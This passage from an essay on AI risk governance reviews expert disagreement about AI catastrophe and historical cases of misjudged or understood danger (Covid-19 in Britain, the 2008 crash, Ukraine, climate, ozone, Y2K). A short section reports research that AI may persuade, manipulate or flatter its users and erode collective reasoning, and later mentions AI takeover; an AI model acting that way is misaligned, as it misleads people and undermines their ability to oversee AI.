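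"Consensus" in this study meant that 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale, which leaves some room for disagreement. The experts had also seen one another's answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and discussion can correct misunderstandings, but agreement after three rounds is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

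In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either sceptical or concerned about AI risk. Each group spent eight weeks reading and discussing the other side's arguments, but this did little to bring their views closer. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

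The groups disagreed much less about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the concerned participants gave about a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics about 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, and how much weight to give theoretical arguments for an unprecedented danger. Both groups could have reasoned in good faith and still moved so little, because most participants probably knew the main arguments already, and eight weeks produced little new evidence about the rest of the century. A government could wait a long time for such people to agree, but it may be able to find measures that both groups would accept, such as tests for the AI abilities that would change the sceptics' minds.

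### Whether AI could weaken the ability to govern it

AI may make it harder for people to agree on the facts. Yang and colleagues describe three ways in which it could damage collective reasoning. AI can persuade and manipulate people, either because someone misuses it or because it flatters its users. It encourages cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to AI and may become worse at thinking for themselves. It also creates feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. They think these effects would strengthen one another, and conclude that humanity's ability to handle risks, including those from AI, may depend on how well its institutions resist these effects.

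The evidence that AI can persuade people is stronger than the evidence about how much this will matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies found that tailoring messages to individuals made them about three percentage points more persuasive, while others found small effects or none. Training a model on whether it convinced its users makes it more persuasive. Three points could decide a close referendum, but if opponents use similar tools, the effects might cancel out.

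Researchers have now studied offloading in randomised trials, whereas earlier work relied mostly on surveys and interviews. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had received help from AI gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work without it. This is good evidence of an effect on individuals, but regulators will usually have AI available. Their own skill would matter mainly when the AI was unavailable, or when it was wrong and someone had to notice.

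The similar errors that Kim and colleagues measured are part of the evidence for feedback loops. Marchal and colleagues describe how the process could continue if an AI system reports some news and other systems take in the report and repeat it, so that a claim with one source seems to have many. That would be the jury theorem's worst case, although they argue only that it could happen. Spiro did not detect models' biases in human forecasts, which is somewhat reassuring, but his study was too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

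For these findings to lead to worse government of AI, the individual harms would have to persist despite institutional checks, such as second opinions and hostile questioning, and outweigh the benefits of AI in the same institutions, including better forecasts. The damage would then have to change decisions. In the earlier example of the response chain, each of the four links holds with probability 0.8. Lowering noticing and agreeing to 0.7 each would reduce the chance of a successful response from 41% to 31%.

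Nobody has measured the drop from 0.8 to 0.7 that this example assumes. A study could get closer by giving teams of regulators a company's safety report with deliberate errors, letting a random half of the teams use AI, and counting the errors each team caught. It could then take the AI away and repeat the exercise. Yang and colleagues say it may be critical to act before AI erodes this capacity. Waiting for these results is risky because institutions that had lost the ability to check AI's claims might not notice the loss.

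## Past crises in which the danger was misjudged

Governments respond slowly to dangers for many reasons, so a slow response is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Anyone who blames bad reasoning needs to show three things:

- the information needed to judge the danger correctly was available at the time;
- the people making the decisions believed something else;
- they would have acted differently, and with better results, if they had judged it correctly.

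If nobody could have known about the danger, the people in charge were unlucky or should have collected more evidence earlier. If they knew and held back, as governments arguably have over climate change, they failed in deciding what to do or in carrying it out. Showing that they would have acted differently with other beliefs is hardest, because nobody can observe what they would have done. The same uncertainty applies to *r*, the share of cases in which leaders who judged a danger correctly would and could avert it.

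After a disaster, people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, and they tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. One submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) urged the inquiry to ask whether judgements were reasonable given what people knew and the options they had. That is the right standard, even though it is convenient for anyone whose decisions turned out badly. Whether a disaster happens doesn't settle whether an official was careless or sensible to ignore a 1% risk of it.

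Studying only cases that ended badly is also misleading. Suppose governments receive 100 warnings of catastrophe, of which 10 are correct, and ignore 80% of both the correct and the false ones. A historian who studies the 10 catastrophes will find that officials ignored the warning in eight of them. But the same officials ignored 72 false alarms, which no public inquiry examined. If heeding any warning does 1 unit of harm and heeding a correct one prevents *L* units of harm, heeding all 100 is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 10. Governments can also err by believing a false warning, as the American and British governments did in 2003 over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

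Britain's response to Covid-19, the American housing crash and the invasion of Ukraine are useful for studying how people misjudge danger, especially where others facing the same danger judged it or acted on it differently. They can't be used to estimate how often misjudgement leads to disaster, because all three ended badly.

### Britain and Covid-19

SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, she argues that the warning signs were there once scientists realised that the virus had spread beyond China and was making far more people in China seriously ill than the official figures showed. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and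 Northern Ireland all knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch it.

The UK government did not speed up its response in February 2020, which Baroness Hallett, the chair of the Covid Inquiry, calls "a lost month". The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* reports that the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee. On 17 February, a group of modellers warned that the virus might be spreading steadily. By the end of that week, towns in northern Italy were going into lockdown.

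However, the 80% figure was a worst case to plan for, not a forecast, so ministers could know it and still think it unlikely. They also had poor information about how far the virus had spread in the UK. On 23 February, the Department of Health had recorded only 13 cases. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, there was too little testing to reveal how far the virus was spreading undetected, and it was not clear until 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. Information about how dangerous the virus could be was therefore available in February, but much of the information about where it was did not yet exist. Officials could have had more of it if they had expanded testing sooner.

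There is better evidence that people in government misjudged the UK's defences than that they misjudged the virus. The health department gave misleading assurances, and many people in government thought the UK was well prepared for a pandemic. Someone who believes a good plan is ready has less reason to hurry, even with accurate information about the threat.

Within ten days of understanding the scale of the epidemic, the government had advised people to avoid social contact, on 16 March, and announced a lockdown, on 23 March. This fairly quick response suggests that wrong beliefs had delayed officials until then.

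Events in autumn 2020 suggest that ignorance was not the main cause of the delay in spring, because better information did not lead to a faster response. By then, scientists understood the virus much better, testing had improved and experts had long predicted a second wave. Yet the government in London brought in restrictions that Hallett considers unlikely to have worked, such as a limit of six people at social gatherings, and began a second lockdown only on 5 November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it waited until 23 October to start a two-week lockdown. Ministers may still have been too hopeful about mild measures, but by this point the weakest part of the response was decision-making.

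Scotland had access to the same scientific advice as England, but it imposed strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. This shows that a government with much the same information could decide sooner. It doesn't prove that Scotland avoided a lockdown because it acted quickly, since the two countries differ in other ways, such as population density.

New Zealand acted early in its epidemic. It went into lockdown on 25 March, two days after Johnson announced the UK's lockdown. New Zealand then had about 200 confirmed cases and no deaths, while the UK had recorded more than 300 deaths. New Zealand's first wave killed 22 people in a population of about five million. But the virus reached New Zealand later, so its officials had more time to watch what happened in Italy, and a remote island country can close its borders more easily. Public trust in the government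 may also have helped. The comparison shows that at least one country could act early, but it doesn't show that New Zealand's officials were better at judging evidence.

#### What a week's delay cost

Hallett says the evidence suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a model of the epidemic to data on deaths, hospital patients and test results in seven English regions, then changed the date of the lockdown:

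| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The interval in the top row implies about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths than the central estimate of 48,600. Under the earlier formula for delay, the death toll doubled with every five to eight days of waiting. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. The estimate of 23,000 therefore covers only the first wave, and the number of deaths avoided over the whole pandemic could have been different.

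In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, criticised how the inquiry had presented the 23,000 figure. The executive summary said that modelling had "established" the effect of an earlier lockdown, which overstated the certainty. The modellers had also moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 was not the effect of the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive. He said the 800-page report used more careful language, and that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

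*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler method, based on the growth in confirmed cases, and also moved the dates of both sets of measures. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and cut the time England needed to spend in lockdown from 69 days to 35. The two studies found effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size, but both assume that the measures caused the epidemic to shrink.

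The mathematician Simon Wood disputes how much of that was due to the lockdown. Case numbers in spring 2020 were unreliable because the rules on who got a test kept changing. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, instead used deaths and data on how long fatal cases lasted to work out when the people who died had caught the virus. He found that fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown took effect on 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK.

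In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model that Knock and colleagues had used. The original allowed the trend in transmission to change only at 12 chosen dates, when the government had announced or changed its measures. When Wood and Wit let the data determine the timing and corrected some assumptions about the course of the disease, they found that infections were falling some days before each of the first two lockdowns. They conclude that the model gives no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

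If Wood and Wit are right, the milder measures did more to slow the spread of the virus than Knock and colleagues thought. But Wood and Wit don't say that lockdowns had no effect, and introducing the milder measures earlier could still have saved many lives. Hallett thinks it might even have made a lockdown unnecessary. The case for acting earlier is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how many deaths that would have prevented.

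Wood also warns that economic damage can shorten lives. He estimates that the UK might have lost about 3 million years of life in an epidemic with few controls. The gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer people widened after the 2008 financial crisis, and he estimates that this amounted to about 9 million lost years. It is hard to say how much of this the crisis caused, and harder to predict the effect of a lockdown. Still, a minister who accepted every forecast of infections could have had a reason to hesitate before imposing one.

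There is good evidence that false confidence and poor information about the spread of the virus delayed the response in February and early March. The evidence that better beliefs would have been enough to prevent the delay is weaker, because the same governments delayed again in the autumn, when they knew more.

The inquiry's treatment of the following winter shows how to avoid hindsight. In the second half of 2021, the four governments relied heavily on vaccines. This largely worked, because the vaccines held up well against the Omicron variant, which was also less severe than its predecessors. Hallett still judges the decision by what could have happened, and criticises the governments for having no detailed plan for a variant that could escape immunity, although their advisers had repeatedly called this the biggest strategic risk.

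### Wall Street and the housing bubble

American house prices rose steeply until about 2006 and then collapsed. Banks had bundled many mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. When borrowers stopped paying, the losses set off the 2008 financial crisis.

The bankers may have known the market was heading for a crash but kept selling because their bonuses depended on it, or they may have sincerely believed prices would hold up. If they knew, regulators should change how banks pay their staff, but if they didn't, even people with perfect incentives could have made the same mistake.

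Testimony can hardly separate these explanations, because after a crash almost everyone says they didn't foresee it, and those who admit they did could be sued. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a banker foresaw the crash. If 95% of bankers who foresaw it would deny it, and 99% of those who didn't would say the same, a denial raises the chance that the banker was sincerely mistaken from 50% to only 51%.

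Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked instead at what finance professionals did with their own homes. They used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to select about 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities, and traced their purchases and sales in public property records. They compared them with similar-sized groups of stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialise in property. Both groups also had well-paid jobs but no special knowledge of the mortgage market.

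Managers who expected a crash might still have sold mortgage securities to earn bonuses, but they had no such incentive to overpay for their own homes. Those who saw the danger should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least been slower than the comparison groups to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones. Cheng and colleagues found that, on average, managers neither timed the market nor were cautious. Some groups of managers were especially aggressive in putting more of their own money into housing.

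Bankers' home purchases are stronger evidence than their denials because those who foresaw the crash would probably have been less likely to buy. If 5% of them would have bought a second home in 2005, compared with 15% of those who didn't foresee it, a purchase raises the chance that a banker was sincerely mistaken from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, and one purchase proves little, but a pattern across hundreds of people is harder to dismiss.

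Housing decisions are still an imperfect measure of what people believe about house prices. People buy homes to be near a school or to have room for a baby, and a family may stay put even if it expects prices to fall. The comparison groups of analysts and lawyers help with this, because they have similar family reasons for moving or staying. Wealth is a bigger problem, since a manager with a large bonus might buy a holiday home despite doubts about the market. The sample also leaves out chief executives, who may have known more or less than their staff.

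Managers may also have seen only part of the danger. Mortgage News Daily's *Study Suggests Mortgage Market Insiders Just as Oblivious to Housing Crash* points out that, however much they knew about the risks in subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit), they typically didn't expect those risks to spread to the wider housing market, so someone could have had serious doubts about loans in Nevada and still felt safe buying a house in New Jersey.

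The study also doesn't show why the managers were wrong. Money can influence beliefs as well as actions, and people who earn a living from rising house prices have a reason not to look closely at arguments that prices will fall. Finnveden's point that people can more easily believe what suits them when the truth is unclear would apply here. If that happened on Wall Street, changing how banks paid their staff might also have made the staff's beliefs more accurate. The published version of the study concludes fairly modestly that explanations based on incentives also need to account for beliefs.

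It is less clear whether the managers could have known better. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also looked at property lawyers in an early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, and found that the lawyers did better than the managers in their own home transactions. Perhaps some people close to the market noticed trouble that the managers missed, but property lawyers may simply be good at buying and selling property. The draft's subtitle offers "bad luck" as a third explanation, and the data can't rule it out. Someone in 2005 might reasonably have put the chance of a nationwide collapse at 10%, bought a house and lost money.

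The failure in this case, at least among these managers, was in noticing the danger. The evidence about their beliefs is unusually good, but whether better beliefs would have led them to prevent the crash is almost entirely guesswork. A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold their own house, said nothing and gone on selling securities. If one bank had withdrawn from the business, its competitors could have taken its customers.

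### The warnings about Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of American and British warnings. In November 2021, President Biden had sent CIA director William Burns to tell President Putin that an invasion would bring severe economic sanctions, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The two governments also told the public an unusual amount, including maps of the expected attack, Russian troop numbers and formations, and even possible dates (Euronews, 2022).

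Many of the people who were warned that Russia would attack Ukraine did not believe it. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, is most critical of European intelligence services, which had access to the warnings and refused to accept them. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, summarising the same investigation, describes American and British diplomats leaving Kyiv in mid-February 2022 after destroying secret equipment. That month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, both went to Moscow believing they could still talk Putin out of an attack.

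The people who doubted the information had therefore heard it before the attack, but several things made it hard to believe.

The first reason to doubt the warning was the record of the agencies that gave it. American and British intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq, and they could not show most of their evidence without exposing their sources. An analyst might start with a 10% estimate of the chance of a full-scale invasion and think there is a 90% chance that the agencies would give this warning if one were coming. If the analyst thinks there is only a 5% chance that they would give it if no invasion were coming, the warning should raise the estimate to 67%. If Iraq has made the analyst put the chance of such a false alarm at 30%, the warning should raise the estimate only to 25%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same warning and still disagree because they trust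 the agencies to different degrees.

Some of the details also sounded wrong. In January 2022, the British government said that Moscow was considering the politician Yevhen Murayev as leader of a conquered Ukraine. According to Nasha Niva, many people thought the idea absurd because Murayev was a nobody. An odd detail like this may well be true, since planners can be badly informed, but it makes outsiders trust the whole warning less.

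The Americans and British publicly exposed Putin's plans in the hope of deterring him, so a doubter could also see their warnings as pressure rather than a sincere forecast. If the exposure had deterred him, there would have been no invasion, and the agencies would have looked wrong again.

Perhaps most importantly, invading Ukraine looked like a terrible idea. According to NDTV, many European officials could not believe that a full-scale war was possible in Europe in the 21st century. The head of the French armed forces said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much damage, and that Putin had other options. They were largely right about the damage. Taipei Times reports that the CIA and MI6, which had foreseen the invasion, assumed that Russia would quickly take over the country.

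The doubters wrongly assumed that Putin saw the costs as they did. Euronews reported that Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, described him at the time as isolated and badly advised. If the invasion was an avoidable mistake, the doubters failed to predict it partly because they did not expect Putin to make one. The same assumption could mislead anyone who expects self-interest to keep AI companies and governments from taking reckless risks.

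It is harder to tell what people in Kyiv believed. NDTV counts President Zelenskyy among the sceptics, and many Ukrainians plainly were sceptical. But a president who expected an invasion might still sound calm in public to keep investors from withdrawing their money and people from fleeing. Zelenskyy said later in 2022 that open warnings would have cost Ukraine's economy billions of dollars a month. That may have been his reason, or he may have been presenting a misjudgement as a strategy. Without private records from the time, his public statements are as weak a guide to his beliefs as the bankers' denials were to theirs.

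In this case, the failure came at the second link, agreeing. The United States and Britain noticed the danger, decided what to do and did much of it, but other governments rejected the facts. The evidence that they did so is strong for several European intelligence services and weaker for the Ukrainian government.

Wider agreement that Russia would invade might not have prevented the war. The American government was convinced and threatened Putin with sanctions, and he invaded anyway. French and German threats might have added some pressure, since Europe bought much of Russia's gas, but Putin seems to have misjudged the war so badly that more threats may not have stopped him. Limiting the damage was more realistic because it didn't depend on changing Putin's mind. Even an official who put the chance of an invasion at only 25% had good reason to take modest precautions. Ukraine could have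 called up reservists earlier, laid more mines along the roads from Crimea and moved people out of the towns nearest the border.

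## Past crises in which the danger was understood

People sometimes understand a danger for decades and do little about it. At other times they act before scientists have settled the question, or spend heavily on a danger that may have been small. These cases help show how often accurate beliefs lead to useful action.

### Climate change

From the late 1970s, the oil company Exxon (later ExxonMobil) had its own scientists study how burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade. Models by academic and government scientists from about the same period averaged 0.19 °C per decade.

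Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections matched what later happened, depending on how the two are compared and whether several scenarios from one document count separately. Projections with wide error bars pass this test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a "skill score". A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores 0%. The company's projections averaged 67%, and the independent models averaged 69%.

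In public, the company stressed doubt. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. The company's own scientists had reported about as much uncertainty as academics did, and had never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. Supran and Oreskes have supported campaigns and lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but other researchers can check the projections against the temperature record.

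It is harder to say how much difference the company's honesty would have made. Its scientists published some of the projections in journals, and academics knew as much, so governments didn't need Exxon to tell them about the danger. The company mainly withheld its public agreement, which could have mattered because an oil company that admits its product is dangerous is harder to dismiss than an environmental group.

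Cost and free-riding would have remained. Each country pays for its own cuts in emissions and shares the benefits with everyone else. In 1992 most of the world's governments, including the US government, signed a UN convention that treated warming as a danger. Five years later, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. Senators could hold that position while accepting all the science. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that followed, then let its emissions rise and withdrew in 2011.

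The European Union, where organised denial was weaker, has cut its emissions by about a third since 1990, while American emissions have changed much less. That suggests doubt contributed to the American delay, although Europe's figure also reflects the closure of inefficient factories in formerly communist countries. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Manufactured doubt probably explains a substantial part of the American delay and a much smaller part of the world's, but nobody has measured either share.

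The two causes also interact. Solar panels became cheap largely because governments subsidised them and manufacturers learned from making more of them. If doubt delayed those subsidies by ten years, it also kept the cost of acting high for longer.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly break down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

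Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more.

When Molina and Rowland published this, nobody had observed any ozone loss. American consumers began to avoid spray cans anyway, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Then progress stalled. Estimates of the eventual loss rose above 15% at the end of the 1970s and fell below 5% a few years later. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

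Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed CFCs, while others suspected changes in winds or solar activity. They still disagreed on 16 September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The strongest evidence against CFCs came from research flights over Antarctica that same month.

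The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, because halving CFC emissions would still have let the gases build up in the atmosphere. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a gas that lasts about a century, so about 1 unit disappears each year. If factories release 5 units a year, halving that to 2.5 still adds 1.5 units a year. The protocol required members to review the science at least every four years, however, and in 1990, with better evidence, they agreed to phase CFCs out completely. The review clause let governments agree on a first step while they still disagreed about how bad the danger was.

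Scientific assessment is one of several proposed explanations for why governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. In 1986, NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published a joint review by about 150 scientists, which gave negotiators a common starting point. However, governments already knew much of the same science in 1985, when they met in Vienna and agreed to no cuts.

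Industry had few substitutes for CFCs ready for sale when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, so their availability is not enough to explain the agreement. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because CFCs were cheaper. In 1986 it estimated that it could bring them to market in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The treaty therefore helped create the substitutes that later made compliance easy.

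It also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of them, but they were a small part of its business, and it could hope to profit from their replacements. It preferred an international limit to an American law that would not bind its foreign competitors.

The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, which stopped members from buying CFCs from non-members, gave other countries a reason to join. These penalties better explain why the treaty spread than why the first countries signed.

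The low cost of acting was probably decisive. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if it acted alone, so the largest producer had little reason to free-ride. But without Molina and Rowland's theory, nobody would have had a reason to replace CFCs, which were cheap and seemed harmless.

### The year 2000 problem

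Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program might then reject a valid bank card or miscalculate someone's age. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and Slate puts the worldwide total at $300–500 billion. When the date changed, computers failed in hundreds of minor ways, but no major disruption followed.

Thomas (2017), who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the Y2K problem, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that the danger was real. In 1997, for example, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to the last day of 1999, and the security system locked everyone in or out. At an Australian aluminium plant, a related date error on the last day of 1996 shut down the control system and damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant heard about it in time to prevent the same failure.

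Another of Thomas's examples could support either side. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and only about three had a fault. But Kraft considered every controller critical, and a fault could have forced it to stop a production line or destroy food.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, yet the country had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had ignored the warnings also reopened in January 2000 with few problems. Quiggin thinks governments and companies should have repaired only the most critical systems and fixed the others if they failed.

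*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, calls the American spending necessary but admits that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggests that other countries made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and learned from those that had started earlier. Quiggin replies that if copying others was effective, Australia should have done it too. The committee also reports that experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail, but that tests by late 1999 indicated a rate of 0.001%.

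A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country is weak evidence about whether the Y2K bug was dangerous. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the bug would have done serious damage without repairs. If thorough repairs had a 95% chance of preventing that damage, a quiet New Year lowers the 50% only to 49%. A quiet New Year in a country that did almost nothing is stronger evidence. If that country had only a 20% chance of escaping damage from a dangerous bug, the 50% falls to 17%. If late repairs and borrowed solutions raised its chance of escaping to 60%, the 50% falls only to 38%.

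People who prevent a disaster find it hard to get credit, because the best evidence that they were right would be damage in places where no one took precautions. That evidence never appears if everyone prepares, or if the preparations also protect those who did nothing.

Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on the problem, argued that private companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have let them waste the money (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). But companies could overspend for the same reasons as governments. Quiggin points out that a manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while nobody would punish one who spent too much. Thomas adds that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to replace it.

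Neither of the two governments Quiggin examined, the American and the Australian, properly compared the costs and benefits of Y2K repairs afterwards. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepts that the repairs were valuable for organisations whose critical systems depended on dates, but he still thinks they wasted a lot of other people's time and money. If he is right, people correctly identified the danger but badly overestimated its extent.

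According to *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, 2009), climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K warnings before 2000, but in later debates they began to cite them as an example of a false scare.

### How often warnings turn out to be false

An earlier report by the European Environment Agency had suggested the year 2000 problem as a possible false alarm to study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's 2013 review of false alarms covered only health and the environment. For this review, Hansen and Tickner interviewed experts and searched for cases that critics had called over-regulation or needless scares (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*). They found 88, most from a handful of books and articles.

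They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and strong evidence later showed that the suspected risk wasn't real. Four cases qualified. Their verdicts on all 88 were:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk, such as acid rain or damage to the ozone layer | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Governments took no regulatory action | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
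| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. The figure of 4 in 88 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the number of false alarms would rise to 36 if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out mistaken warnings that governments ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which still led some parents not to vaccinate their children.

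The list isn't a random sample of warnings either, because it contains only those that somebody had called false and leaves out the ones that everyone accepted. On the other hand, some critics may have had an interest in dismissing real risks. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

A different sample gives a much higher rate. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government officials or campaigners.

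Heeding warnings can be worthwhile even at Mazur's rate. By the earlier calculation for true and false warnings, heeding all 31 is worthwhile if heeding a valid one prevents harm greater than about 1.7 times the cost of heeding a warning. For Hansen and Tickner's list, the threshold is about 3.1 times that cost if only the 28 confirmed risks were real. Both figures assume that every response works and costs the same.

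False alarms can do serious harm. In 1976, after soldiers in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It suspended the programme after vaccinating about 40 million people, because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee hardly discussed this. Storing it would have kept most of the protection at much less risk, though officials worried that they couldn't distribute the vaccine fast enough once an epidemic began.

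### Six cases compared

| Case | Did people notice the danger? | Did they agree on it? | Did they act in time? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, by the late 1970s | Scientists largely did, the public less so | No | Cost and free-riding, made worse by manufactured doubt |
| Ozone layer | Yes, from 1974 | Enough to sign a first treaty | Mostly | Uncertain science and, until 1986, industry resistance |
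| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Yes, in English-speaking countries | Yes, and perhaps too much | Judging which systems needed repair |
| Covid-19 in Britain | Partly | Late in spring 2020, sooner in autumn | No | False confidence in spring, slow decisions in autumn |
| 2008 crash | Mostly not | No | No | Wrong beliefs about house prices |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Yes, in Washington and London | No | Only partly | Disbelief that Putin would invade |

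These six famous cases suggest that accurate beliefs lead to action more reliably when acting benefits whoever pays for it, though they can't show how often each obstacle occurs. A bank that repaired its computers protected its own business, and the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost but gets a small share of the benefit. So the share of cases in which better judgement would avert disaster, *r* in the earlier formula, probably varies a great deal between dangers.

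The ozone case also shows that people can act before they agree on everything. They had to take the danger seriously enough to accept a first step, which the treaty let them correct later.

One helpful similarity between AI and the ozone problem is that only a few companies build the most advanced systems. An AI takeover would also harm the people who caused it, perhaps within a few years, whereas an oil executive in 1980 could expect to escape most of the effects of climate change. Both facts give developers and governments a reason to cooperate.

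But AI is changing much faster. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and the Montreal Protocol, while ChatGPT is only four years old. An AI treaty reviewed every four years would be badly out of date by the first review.

There is also no agreed measure of the danger from AI. Scientists could measure the ozone above Antarctica and the tonnes of CFCs produced, so "halve production" had a clear meaning. Governments can count the computer chips a company uses, but the danger from a given number of chips changes as developers find better methods. It is easier to test what a model can do than how likely it is to do harm. In June 2026, the American government and Anthropic couldn't agree on how serious a weakness was, even though both knew about it.

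The largest difference may be money. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell something else, but advanced AI is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which puts them in a position more like Exxon's. The abilities that make a model valuable can also make it dangerous. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it. Developers can add safeguards, but they have no equivalent of the replacement gases, which did the same job in a refrigerator with much less damage to the ozone layer.

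## Why shared knowledge of the danger may not be enough

A simple game gives a rough idea of when better knowledge of the danger would stop two AI developers from racing to build superintelligence, and when they would race anyway.

### A game of holding back or racing

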